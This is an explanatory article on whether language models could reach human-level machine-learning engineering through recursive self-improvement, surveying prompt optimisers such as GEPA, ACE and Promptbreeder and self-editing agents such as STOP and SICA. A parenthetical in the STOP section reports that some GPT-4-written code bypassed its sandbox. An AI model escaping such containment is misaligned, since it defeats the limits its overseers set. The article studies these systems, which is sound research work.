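# Could language models reach human-level machine-learning engineering by improving their own prompts and training signals?

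## What is the proposed path from better prompts to machine-learning engineering?

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text and produces a likely continuation. Instructions, computer code and plans for experiments are also text, so a model can write its own instructions, rewrite the program that runs it, or produce examples for its own further training. If each change also makes the system better at finding the next one, the process is called recursive self-improvement, an idea people discussed decades before large language models existed.

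Some people hope, and others worry, that a model could reach the level of a human machine-learning engineer this way. Such an engineer builds, trains, debugs and tunes models until they meet a stated target. Deciding which research is worth doing is a separate job. In the narrow form of the idea, only the prompts improve and the model itself never changes. In the broad form, AI systems and a laboratory's staff, code and computers all contribute to training the next model. People often confuse the two by treating evidence for one as evidence for the other.

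### The parts of a self-improving system

A model's weights are the numbers inside it, billions of them in a large model. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. The base model is the trained model that a loop starts from, before anyone adds a prompt, a program around it or further training. A prompt is the text the model is given to work from, including any standing instructions. A model by itself only produces answers. Programmers turn it into an agent, which can run code and carry on through a long task, by wrapping it in a scaffold (also called a harness), a program that supplies the prompts, tools and memory and controls the order of steps. A training signal is whatever the training process uses to update the weights: worked examples, labels, or rewards for good answers.

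Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field, write an agent at time t as a pair:

Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights and Σ (sigma) for the scaffold. The scaffold is Σ = (p, m, T, g), where p is the prompts, m the memory, T the tools and g the control logic. An agent also has a temporary state, such as the conversation so far, which disappears when the task ends. Changes to that state don't count as self-improvement under this definition. For example, a model that corrects itself in one conversation but repeats the error in the next has not changed θ or Σ.

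Nearly all the schemes run on one cycle. Something proposes a change, the changed system runs on a set of tasks, something scores the result, the change stays if the score went up, and the cycle starts again. The part that proposes is the improver. The part that scores, and so decides what stays, is the evaluator. In symbols, slightly simplified from Ren and colleagues:

Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁, …, Aₜ, E)

E is the output of running the agent on its tasks (a score, a critique, a suggested edit), and U is the rule that turns this output into a lasting change. E must come from the agent's own running. The formula doesn't require U to improve, so it also covers ordinary prompt tuning, where a program improves the prompt for some task but its improver is no more skilled at the end than at the start, however large the gain.

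A small working example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released on 7 March 2026, according to Verdent. In Karpathy's description, quoted in the guide *karpathy/autoresearch*, a coding agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the edit, and repeats the process overnight. The evaluator is the number of bits the small model needs to encode each byte of validation text, and lower is better. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* calls this "the most stripped-down working instance of recursive self-improvement". That stretches the term, because the process improves the small model but doesn't change the agent's own weights or instructions.

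Loops differ most in which part of the pair they change. A prompt loop changes only p. The improver, often another copy of the same model, reads the failures and rewrites the instructions. A scaffold loop may change anything in Σ, including the tools, the memory and the control code, so a prompt loop is a special case of a scaffold loop. When the whole scaffold can be edited, the edits can extend to the code that proposes changes, so the improver can improve along with the system it works on. A weight loop keeps Σ fixed and changes θ. The agent attempts tasks, a checker picks out the good attempts, and a training procedure updates the weights on them. For instance, to learn four-digit multiplication, a model could write out its working for thousands of random problems and be trained only on those in which a short program found every line correct.

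Scaffold changes are usually quick and easy to undo. Weight changes take longer and cost more, but they alter what the model does under any prompt. They also require access to the weights θ, which outsiders lack unless the owner has published them.

### From Good's argument to the metaprompt

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), having sketched it in 1959 in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In a famous line, Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity need ever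 make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations tend to drop that condition, including the one that opens the survey by Ren and colleagues.

Good's argument does not transfer easily to a language model that rewrites its prompts. He began with a machine already better than any human at design, while a prompt-rewriting model may have to reach human level before his reasoning applies. He also didn't say how much better each machine's successor would be. If each successor is only slightly better, and the margin keeps shrinking, progress eventually stalls.

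The main question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) is how much further improvement a given improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear reaction dies away if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is below 1. Above 1, the reaction is "critical" and grows by itself. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky warned that he was not arguing by analogy, but people discussing language models later also spoke of systems "going critical".

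Ren and colleagues describe several programs that researchers had meanwhile built or designed to edit themselves. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the early 1980s, stored its rules of thumb as pieces of code that it could rewrite and test. In practice, it relied on its human user to interpret the output and remove rules that had gone wrong. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, is at the opposite extreme. It may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward. Today's loops fall between the two. Most rely on a test score, which is easier to obtain than a human judgment but gives a much weaker guarantee than a proof.

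The word "metaprompt" came into use with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued that writing a good prompt for every task took too much human time, and proposed having the model do it. Their metaprompt is a general phrase that the model expands into a specific prompt once someone attaches a question. For example, "This problem asks us to" leads the model to state the problem before solving it. A more elaborate metaprompt tells a story about a machine that selects the world's best-qualified expert to answer the question, and the expert then answers. "Meta-prompting" now has a broader meaning, which is asking a model to write or revise prompts for itself or another copy of itself.

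Reynolds and McDonell's metaprompt runs once and no evaluator scores it, so their method is not a loop. One of their own demonstrations defines f(x) as x times x and asks GPT-3 for f(f(3)). Told to split the problem into steps, GPT-3 arrives at 27 instead of 81, and nothing in the method would catch the mistake.

They also had a theory of why prompts matter so much. On French-to-English translation, a bare prompt with the names of the two languages and a colon scored 33.3 on one version of GPT-3, against 27.9 for the original GPT-3 paper's format with ten worked examples. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. They concluded that worked examples often teach the model nothing and only point it to a task it has already learned. This was one experiment on one task, but the idea has lasted, and people now call it elicitation, which means getting a model to show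 an ability it already has rather than giving it a new one. If prompts work mainly by elicitation, a prompt loop can't take a model beyond the abilities it gained in training.

Nobody knew how much ability better prompts could still uncover in existing models. After ChatGPT appeared, one forum commenter who had watched prompting reveal one ability after another wondered whether a model that still seemed rather dim might be a single prompt away from going supercritical. The commenter acknowledged that the scenario might be absurd.

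### The 2023 proposal

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and its risks, turned speculation of this kind into an engineering plan. The post is *Will GPT-5 be able to self-improve?* (2023), and its author is Nathan Helm-Burger, to judge by the prediction market that the post calls the author's own. The plan is for a company that owns a leading model, has its code and weights, and can spend millions of dollars. It goes like this:

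1. Engineers write a wide variety of prompt templates, and a program applies each of them to every potentially relevant academic paper and open-source code repository. These prompts ask the model to summarise, and to extract anything that might improve a language model.
2. Further prompts ask the model to turn what it extracted into code.
3. The program checks whether the code compiles and runs. If it fails, the error messages go back to the model with a request to debug.
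4. Code that runs goes into the training of small toy models on many small datasets.
5. Changes that look at least a little promising there move up to medium-sized training runs, and those that still look promising move up to large ones.

Meta-questions also prompt the model to improve or diversify the original templates and to suggest how the low-compute tests could filter out more bad ideas before the compute-heavy runs begin. In the notation above, the meta-questions revise Σ, successful training changes produce a new θ, and the new model can then take over as improver. The proposal is therefore of the broad kind and contains a prompt loop, so showing that models can tune prompts would support only that loop.

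The author guessed, extrapolating from personal use, that about 0.1% of the ideas would succeed. GPT-4's code worked about 95% of the time on common beginners' problems and about 5% of the time on novel, awkward ones for which a web search had already failed, and improving a language model would presumably be harder still. A 0.1% success rate is enough if the process can test millions of candidates in parallel and tell real improvements from false positives, since a million tries would yield a thousand real improvements. The author thought that GPT-4 was very close to good enough for this and that GPT-5 would be good enough, with about 95% confidence that the scheme would work for at least a few rounds. The author called it "unclear" whether progress would then taper off or accelerate.

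Most of the post answers objections. One is that language models merely interpolate between existing ideas. The author partly agrees, but replies that recombining published work would be enough for the first few cycles, after which the improved model might have ideas of its own. All the later cycles depend on that possibility. Another objection is that improvements are too hard to find. In response, the author cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said that many small improvements separated GPT-3 from GPT-4. That shows that small improvements exist and add up, but it is weaker evidence that a model could find them, because OpenAI's staff found the ones he described.

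The large number of attempts is meant to overcome the objection that models write unreliable code. The author accepts that models were not agentic enough to start such a process unprompted, but says people would build and start it. The last objection was that AutoGPT and BabyAGI, programs that outsiders built around GPT-4 in the hope of creating an autonomous agent, had made no visible progress. The author had expected such light efforts to fail and saw their failure as almost no evidence against a serious effort. Commenters disputed this at length.

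The argument depends more on how much computing power the tests would need. When commenters on the post asked what a million tests would take, the author replied that the improvements worth having would be obvious in a model of 100,000 parameters (weights) and would still show at a million, ten million and so on up to ten billion, so cheap runs could identify which ideas deserved an expensive one. The author conceded that recursive self-improvement would probably not take off if the improvements were too subtle to show up without a full multimillion-dollar training run. Experiments can check whether the improvements appear in small models, but they can't check the 0.1% figure.

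The 2023 plan would chain together techniques similar to ones already in use, and use the output of each round to run the next. *Examples of AI Improving AI* (Woodside, 2023), a list published by the Center for AI Safety, had 39 entries by October 2023. In one, language models evolved prompts with a genetic algorithm. In others, they helped automate machine-learning experiments or criticised and revised their own drafts.

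Helm-Burger's play-money market on Manifold, *Will GPT-5 be capable of recursive self-improvement?*, posed a much harder question. GPT-5 would have to make several clear improvements to itself, with later steps demonstrably better at producing further improvements than earlier ones. It would have to do this with minimal prompt engineering and scaffolding, and with less than 3% of the computation that went into its training. Gains that soon level off would not count. Traders at one point put the chance at 16%. Much of the gap between 16% and 95% comes from the difference between "recursive" and "a few rounds". At the end of 2023 Helm-Burger added in a comment that a gain as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would probably take 50% to 100% of the original training computation, though early signs should still be visible within the 3%.

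The post was a forecast made before GPT-5 existed. OpenAI announced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the date on which Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) resolved. Karpathy's autoresearch has since carried out something like the toy-training stage on a single graphics processor, with an agent that does not change.

### What the path needs

Better prompts can lead to a machine-learning engineer only if three claims hold. One is that the loop improves the model's work, including on tasks not used in the scoring. The 95% confidence in the 2023 post applies to roughly this claim, over a few rounds.

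Another claim is that the loop improves itself, so that a later version finds improvements that an earlier version would have missed with the same budget. The post described this as "unclear". If it doesn't happen, the process is repeated rounds of ordinary tuning.

The remaining claim, that the gains reach the level of a human engineer, does not follow from the other two. A loop could get better at improving itself for ten rounds and still plateau below that level, by a margin that depends on how good the base model was. A model could also reach that level through training that people designed and ran, without any self-improvement.

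## How far can a model get by improving its prompts?

The job of a prompt loop is easy to state exactly. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, write it as a maximisation problem. Slightly simplified, it reads:

p* = arg max_p E[ μ(Φ(x; p, θ), m) ], using at most B runs

Here x is a task, and m is the information needed to grade the output, such as the correct answer or a set of unit tests. Φ is the whole system, which attempts the task using prompts p and fixed weights θ. The metric μ scores the output from 0 to 1, E averages that score over all the tasks the system might meet, and arg max picks the prompts with the highest average. The budget B matters because every run takes time and money.

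Nobody can compute this average, since it includes tasks that nobody has posed yet. Instead, a loop scores prompts on a sample of tasks and keeps the one that does best. Part of that prompt's lead is luck, and the amount of luck grows as the loop tries more prompts. A fair estimate of the average requires testing the prompt on tasks the loop never saw or used for scoring.

### From guessing to written criticism

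Early methods relied on trial and error. Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, shows a model some inputs with their correct outputs and asks what instruction would connect them. It collects many candidate instructions, scores each one and keeps the best. Zhou and colleagues also tried repeating the process, generating variations on the best instructions in each round. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2024) reports that quality levelled off after about three rounds and that Zhou's group gave up on the loop.

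In Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), which Yang and colleagues introduced later in 2023, the model is given earlier prompts with their scores and tries to write a better one. The best-known prompt it produced is "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". Fernando and colleagues compared several methods on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, using Google's PaLM 2-L. The model scored 66.5% with a standard request to think step by step, 77.9% with APE's prompt and 80.2% with OPRO's.

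A score can show that a prompt is mediocre but not why. In ProTeGi, a 2023 method, a model therefore examines the wrong answers, writes down what is wrong with the prompt, and edits the prompt to fix it. Pryzant and colleagues, who developed the method, compare the written criticism to a gradient, which in ordinary training is a list of numbers that gives the direction to adjust each weight to reduce the error. The criticism can be specific. In an example from *Promptimus* (2026), a model gave descriptive text where the task called for codes from a fixed list, and the proposed fix was to add an explicit constraint to the prompt.

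TextGrad, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, extends the idea to systems that call a model several times. A model criticizes the final answer, then uses that criticism to criticize the step before it, and so on back to the prompts. This resembles gradient descent only loosely. A small enough gradient-descent step reduces the error, but a written criticism is a model's guess about what went wrong, and the edit it suggests may make things worse.

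DSPy, a programming framework, includes several such optimisers. The programmer describes a system as a set of modules and leaves the wording of the prompts to an optimiser. One optimiser, MIPROv2, chooses instructions and worked examples together, and uses a statistical model to decide which combinations to test.

### One round of GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines written criticism with evolution. One of its test sets is HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. The system searches using the question itself, summarises what it finds, and then writes a second search query. The starting prompt for that second query was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

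Suppose the question is how many people lived in 2011 in the island group that includes the parish of Ponta do Pargo. This question is invented, as are the scores below, but the repair in step 4 comes from a prompt that GEPA actually produced. One round goes like this:

1. **Run.** The first search finds a page about the parish. The model then writes the query "Ponta do Pargo population 2011", which finds the same page again, and the system answers with the population of the parish.
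2. **Score.** The answer is wrong and scores 0. The evaluator also returns a line of text noting that the system never retrieved the page on Madeira.
3. **Diagnosis.** A model reads the prompt, the record of the run, the score and the evaluator's text. It concludes that the second query only repeated the first search, and that nothing in the prompt warned against this.
4. **Revision.** The same model rewrites the prompt. Under the new version, the second query should look for what the first search missed. If the summary covers a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the query should target the region, for example "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".
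5. **Test.** The system tries the same small batch of questions again. If it had one of three right before and now has two, the new prompt joins a pool of candidates and GEPA scores it on a separate validation set. If the score has not gone up, GEPA discards the new prompt.

Which prompt in the pool the next round revises matters a lot. Always revising the one with the best average tends to get stuck, because the loop uses its limited runs on small variations of one idea. GEPA instead finds the prompts that do best on each validation question. It drops any prompt that another matches or beats on every question, then picks at random among the rest, favouring those that lead on more questions. A prompt with a poor average can therefore stay in the pool if it is the only one that solves some hard question.

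Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule by itself on four sets of tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The rule raised the average score by 12.44 points. Always taking the top prompt, roughly what TextGrad does, raised it by 6.05 points, and keeping the top four, in the style of ProTeGi, raised it by 5.11.

They then compared whole methods on six sets of tasks, including question answering, instruction following and competition mathematics. The average test scores were:

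| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.23 | 53.03 |
| GRPO (changes the weights) | 48.91 | – |
| MIPROv2 | 47.84 | 58.67 |
| TextGrad | – | 59.14 |
| GEPA | 54.85 | 65.22 |

GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, without changing the model's weights. GRPO used 24,000 runs on each set of tasks, while GEPA used an average of 3,936 (counting its variant with merging). This is good evidence that changing prompts can improve a model faster than changing weights when the number of runs is limited. It is weaker evidence about which method would score higher with more runs, because GRPO stopped at 24,000. GRPO did better on the thirty problems of AIME-2025, a mathematics competition, where it raised Qwen3 8B's score from 27.33% to 38% and GEPA raised it to 32%. However, that gap amounts to about two problems.

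The starting prompts were also very bare. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 38% to 69% on HotpotQA, where the original instruction for the second search was a single sentence that did not explain what the search was for. The comparison did not include a prompt written by a careful human engineer, so anyone who explained the task properly may have achieved some of the same gain.

Gains on validation data don't always carry over to the test. With Qwen3 8B, the starting prompt scored 36.90% on an instruction-following test, while a variant of GEPA that also merges prompts from separate lines of descent scored 28.23%.

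### Playbooks and context collapse

GEPA's prompts are up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which Agrawal and colleagues count as an advantage. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic Context Engineering* that language models, unlike people, work better from long, detailed instructions, and that optimisers that favour short prompts drop details an agent needs, such as how a particular tool behaves.

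Zhang and colleagues also found that repeated rewriting can ruin a long prompt in a single step, which they call context collapse. They tested an agent on AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, such as email and a file system, which the agent operates by writing code. The agent used an earlier method called Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model rewrites all the accumulated notes at every step. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes. This is one case study, so it doesn't establish how often collapse happens, but it could happen in any loop in which a model keeps rewriting a long text.

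Their own method, ACE (Agentic Context Engineering), keeps a "playbook" of short entries and never rewrites the whole text. Each entry holds a strategy, a fact or a common mistake, along with counts of how often it helped or harmed. A model called the Generator attempts a task. The Reflector, which can be another copy of the same model, reads the attempt and draws lessons from it, and the Curator turns the lessons into a few new entries. Ordinary code then adds these entries and removes near-duplicates. *Promptimus* has a similar safeguard, a mode that makes find-and-replace edits only at the places responsible for particular failures. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, a playbook is arguably as much memory (m) as prompt (p), but the model receives it as text either way.

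Zhang and colleagues tested ACE in two ways. Offline, the system builds its playbook on training tasks and then takes a separate test. Online, it learns during the test, and each answer is scored before the system learns from it. FiNER tests whether the system can choose the right label, out of 139, for items in financial documents, and Formula tests financial calculations. The scores below are for ACE with the open model DeepSeek-V3.1.

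| Method | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| GEPA, offline, with correct answers | 46.4 | 73.5 | 71.5 |
| ACE, offline, with correct answers | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE, offline, without them | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| ACE, online, without them | 59.5 | 67.3 | 78.5 |

ACE hardly needed the correct answers on AppWorld, because it could learn from code that failed to run. A wrong label on FiNER produces no error message. Without the answers, ACE gained almost nothing on FiNER offline and did worse online than with no adaptation. Harmful advice does limited damage if it is rare. When Zhang and colleagues told the Reflector to give harmful advice at one step in five, ACE still reached 76.1% on FiNER. Its score fell to 66.7% when the advice was harmful at every step.

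Other methods of this type have held up less well. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) retested two, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, which store written lessons from past tasks and give them to the agent on later ones. On WebArena, a set of 812 web-browsing tasks, ReasoningBank raised the average score over three runs from 54.8% to 56.3%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). The standard task order tends to go from easy to hard, and when Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered the score by 4.5 points on average. Some stored lessons were sensible advice that could not work, such as using a programming interface in an environment that only allowed browsing. Better descriptions and feedback recovered 31% of the loss.

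The base model also matters. In the original ReasoningBank experiment, stored lessons raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a subset of WebArena from 46.7% to 53.9%. Ye and colleagues' agent, which used a newer model (GPT-5-mini) and a newer scaffold, scored 55.3% on the same subset without stored lessons, and adding them helped little.

Strong models can also benefit. Zhang and colleagues ran ACE with GPT-5.1 on the easier part of AppWorld, where online learning raised the score from 54.2% to 65.8%. They had shuffled the tasks, so an easy-to-hard order can't explain the gain. The 11.6-point gain is slightly larger than the gaps of up to 10 points that Ye and colleagues saw between the best and worst runs of the same experiment.

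### Can the improver itself learn?

Everything so far has been ordinary prompt tuning. ACE's playbook grows, but the instructions for writing playbook entries stay the same.

Promptbreeder takes one step further. It keeps a population of task-prompts P, the instructions for solving problems, and pairs them with mutation-prompts M, the instructions for changing a task-prompt. To make a new task-prompt, it puts the two texts together and gives them to the model:

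P′ = LLM(M + P)

Sometimes it first changes the mutation-prompt in the same way, using a "hyper-mutation" prompt H:

M′ = LLM(H + M)

For instance, M might be "Change this instruction to make it more fun", and H is "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". The new M′ is immediately applied to the paired task-prompt, so the result reflects the quality of both. Promptbreeder draws two members of the population, scores each on 100 random training questions, and replaces the lower-scoring one with a mutated copy of the other. A typical run has 50 members and lasts 20 to 30 generations. H never changes, and neither does the program that runs this process. Agents that edit their own code can remove the limit of a fixed program.

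Promptbreeder scored 83.9% on GSM8K, compared with OPRO's 80.2%, but the methods differ in other ways too, so the gap can't be attributed to the extra step alone. Fernando and colleagues also replaced the changes to mutation-prompts with ordinary mutations, keeping the number of attempts the same. The population's average score fell on seven of eight datasets. Four falls were under 2 points, two were a little over 4, and one, on the commonsense question set StrategyQA, was 16.43. On the eighth dataset, the score rose by 1.79 points. The median change was a loss of about 1.4 points.

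This is some evidence that revising the instructions used to change prompts helps, but it is thin because the runs were small (10 members and 200 evaluations) and the measure was the population's average during training, not the best prompt's accuracy on a held-out test. A varied set of starting prompts mattered more, since replacing it with the plain task description lowered scores by between 2.38 and 13.68 points on every dataset. Evolution as a whole also added fairly little on most benchmarks. Fernando and colleagues generated 2,000 prompts with Promptbreeder's starting procedure and no evolution, and came within 4.3 points of the full method on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, GSM8K, evolution added 18.4 points.

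The most direct test of whether a prompt optimiser can learn is Hu's master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026). Hu's agents met each task only once and had to build up useful experience along the way, as an agent would if its actions had lasting consequences and it could not retry. Hu built two versions of ACE in which the optimiser also kept its own state from one episode to the next. One of them first practised offline on tasks that it could retry. If optimisers can get better at improving prompts this way, both versions should have beaten the corresponding ACE-style systems without that state.

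On AppWorld, neither did so reliably. With a smaller model, the version with memory wrote a much larger playbook and scored worse, which may mean that an untrimmed playbook eventually hurts performance. *Reflection-Enhanced Meta-Optimization* had already proposed a similar addition to a TextGrad-style optimiser in 2025, because the original keeps nothing between runs.

AppWorld may be a poor place to look for the effect. Its tasks resemble each other and use the same apps repeatedly, so lessons for the agent are already very useful and a better optimiser may have little to add. Hu makes much the same observation. But when Hu ran ACE on Toolathlon, a harder and more varied test of tool use, there was no consistent improvement over agents that did not adapt. Without a clear benefit from the playbook, a learning optimiser had little to build on.

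Hu then examined 74 Toolathlon tasks that agents often failed, using an automated procedure that checked each failure against the benchmark's internals and the record of what the agent did. In all 74, the benchmark itself had some problem, and in 35 the agent had also made a mistake. Hu chose tasks with many failures, so these figures don't represent the benchmark as a whole. But a loop can go wrong on faulty tasks like these, when an agent fails because of the fault and then writes down a false lesson about its own behaviour.

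The thesis covers only two variants of one method, so it doesn't prove that prompt optimisers can't learn. Promptbreeder, which could try thousands of prompts on the same kind of question, got a small positive result. Still, Hu's setting is closer than Promptbreeder's to what an engineer does, because nobody can afford to repeat a large training run a thousand times to find the best wording of an instruction.

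A better improver might not help much. Zhang and colleagues kept DeepSeek-V3.1 as the model doing the FiNER tasks and changed only the Reflector. The score was 76.6% with a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the Reflector, 78.3% with DeepSeek itself and 78.5% with the stronger GPT-5.1. If this holds more widely, a loop that improved its own improver would soon gain very little on that task.

Training has apparently made models better at writing prompts. Willison (2025), a programmer, had doubted a year earlier that models could prompt themselves better than a moderately experienced person could, but he found that the leading models had become competent at it. His hunch was that their training data now included good examples of prompting and that companies had deliberately trained them for it.

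### Elicitation or new information?

Reynolds and McDonell's view that prompts mostly point a model to what it already knows leads to an argument that prompt loops have a hard limit. A model with fixed weights is a fixed function from text to next-token probabilities. A loop can search for inputs on which this function performs well, but it can't change the function, so whatever the loop finds must already have been in the weights. A 2025 workshop talk, *On meta prompt optimization and coding agents*, similarly describes prompting as extracting knowledge that models already encode, and proposes feeding the improvements back into the base model afterwards.

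Some results fit the view that better prompts draw out abilities a model already has. The Promptbreeder prompt that scored 83.9% on GSM8K was just "SOLUTION:", while a plain description of the task scored 60.1%. One word can't teach a model arithmetic, so the ability must have been there already. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse to find prompts that lower the score. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins to a mathematics prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model began to copy out the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in. A low score under one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

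Even if the function is fixed, the model can use information it did not learn in training, because the function takes text as input and that text can contain new facts. For example, a prompt can include the results of yesterday's experiment, which the model could not have supplied from its weights however the prompt was worded. The argument is therefore wrong to conclude from "the function is fixed" that "the model can use only what it learned in training".

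The best evidence for this reply comes from a machine-learning engineering task, writing kernels, which are the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write kernels for a recent AMD chip and measured how much of the chip's vector hardware the kernels used. With up to ten attempts and feedback from the compiler, the average was 4.25%. Giving the model relevant passages from technical manuals raised it to 16.33%, and adding MIPROv2 raised it to 19.03%. They then ran GEPA, which looked up manual passages in response to compiler errors and added what it learned to the prompts, and the average reached 30.52%. A single prompt from this process reached 26.85% without access to the manuals during writing, so most of the useful information had ended up in the prompt.

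GEPA improved its prompt on the same kernels that it was scored on, and Agrawal and colleagues call these results early. The kernels are still real improvements, because a program's speed doesn't depend on how it was found, but the experiment doesn't show that the prompt would help with other kernels.

ACE's playbooks also seem to do more than draw out a model's existing knowledge. On FiNER, the offline gain was 7.6 points when the Reflector had access to the correct answers and 0.4 when it did not. That access should have mattered little if the playbooks only drew out what the model already knew. Prompts also carry over between models. Those that GEPA developed for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, more than MIPROv2 or TextGrad achieved by optimizing prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini directly. This suggests that the prompts contain information about the tasks, not just phrases that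 happen to suit one model.

So the experiments show that prompts can do more than elicit abilities a model already has, but the weights may still limit how well it can use what a prompt tells it. On FiNER, with correct answers available, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score by 7.6 points and GPT-5.1's by 7.5, but raised Llama-3.3-70B's, which started lower, by only 2.4. GEPA lowered Llama's score by about 3 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute Llama's smaller gain from ACE to the noisier feedback that weaker models write.

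The new information also needs a source. *MR.PEA*, a paper on optimising prompts without labelled data, notes that the usual methods need tens to hundreds of labelled examples. In the kernel experiment, the information came from a compiler and human-written manuals. For a loop meant to do machine-learning engineering, the natural source is the results of its own training runs, each of which takes far more time and compute than marking a word problem.

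## Can an agent become better at rewriting itself?

A language model could also rewrite the program that runs a prompt loop, since that program is code. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 do this in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*.

### An improver applied to itself

An improver in STOP is a program I that takes a scoring function u, a solution s and a language model L, and tries to return a better solution s′:

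s′ = I(u, s, L)

The solution is itself a program, such as one that solves a puzzle. The first improver, I₀, simply asks the model for several better versions of the solution, scores them with u and returns the best.

Since an improver is also a program, it can be the solution that needs improving. This requires a way to score improvers, and Zelikman and colleagues use the average result of applying the improver to a set of tasks D. They call this average the meta-utility:

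û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

Each new improver is then the output of the previous one applied to itself:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Zelikman and colleagues mainly tested their improvers on a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten bits with a label. The label shows whether a hidden subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones, but a few labels are wrong. A program must predict the correct labels of new strings from the labelled examples. The researchers scored improvers on 20 of these puzzles and tested them on 50 others. With GPT-4, the average test score over five runs rose during the first three rounds, but it fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. A bad rewrite does extra damage in a loop like this because the damaged improver writes the next version.

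GPT-4 had no access to the parity puzzle while rewriting the improver, so it could not write tricks for that puzzle into the code. Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers, produced after four rounds, on five tasks that had not been used to develop it. The scores are percentages.

| Task | Starting solution | First improver | Improver after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| String Grid Distance | 43.9 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
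| Quadratic assignment (modified) | 20.4 | 20.6 | 22.1 |
| 3-SAT | 0 | 21.2 | 75.1 |
| Maxcut | 0 | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| Parity without noise | 50.0 | 59.3 | 81.7 |

GPT-4 wrote known search methods into its improvers, including genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. One version keeps its three best solutions and sometimes explores at random instead of refining them. (Some of the code that GPT-4 wrote also bypassed a sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted programs.)

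The table shows only that the later improver was better at improving other programs. Zelikman and colleagues point out that such an improver need not be better at improving improvers. They also don't count STOP as full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes.

### Agents that edit their own code

STOP's improver was a single short program. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, let a working software agent edit its whole codebase, including its prompts, its tools and the smaller agents it calls on. In each iteration of SICA, as they call the system, the best agent so far reads through an archive of earlier versions and their results, picks one improvement and makes it. The new version then takes the benchmarks and joins the archive. "Best" means the highest utility, which combines the benchmark score (from 0 to 1) with the cost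 and time per problem:

utility = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

Running out of time halves the utility. Under this formula, saving 50 cents per problem is worth as much as gaining 2.5 percentage points on the benchmark, so an agent can raise its utility by costing less as well as by solving more problems.

The benchmarks included 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix real bugs in open-source Python projects. The starting agent solved 17% of them. Iteration 14 solved 53%, and the last, iteration 15, solved 51%. The run cost about $7,000. At first, the agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, but it soon wrote a tool for making smaller changes. At iteration 9, it added a tool for finding where a piece of code is defined.

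The score rose unevenly, reaching 47% at iteration 9 and falling to 27% at iteration 13. With 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the later ups and downs could partly be chance, though the overall rise is too large to be. A more serious problem is that the 53% was measured on the same tasks used to choose which agents the loop built on. The code-finding tool may have benefited from this overlap, since Robeyns and colleagues note that the benchmarks were mostly in Python.

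SICA also always builds on its best agent, and the loop can get stuck if that agent turns out to be a dead end. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this by keeping every working version. (She is not the Zhang behind ACE.) The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, with tests in place of proofs. Each iteration has four steps:

1. **Sampling.** The program picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few children.
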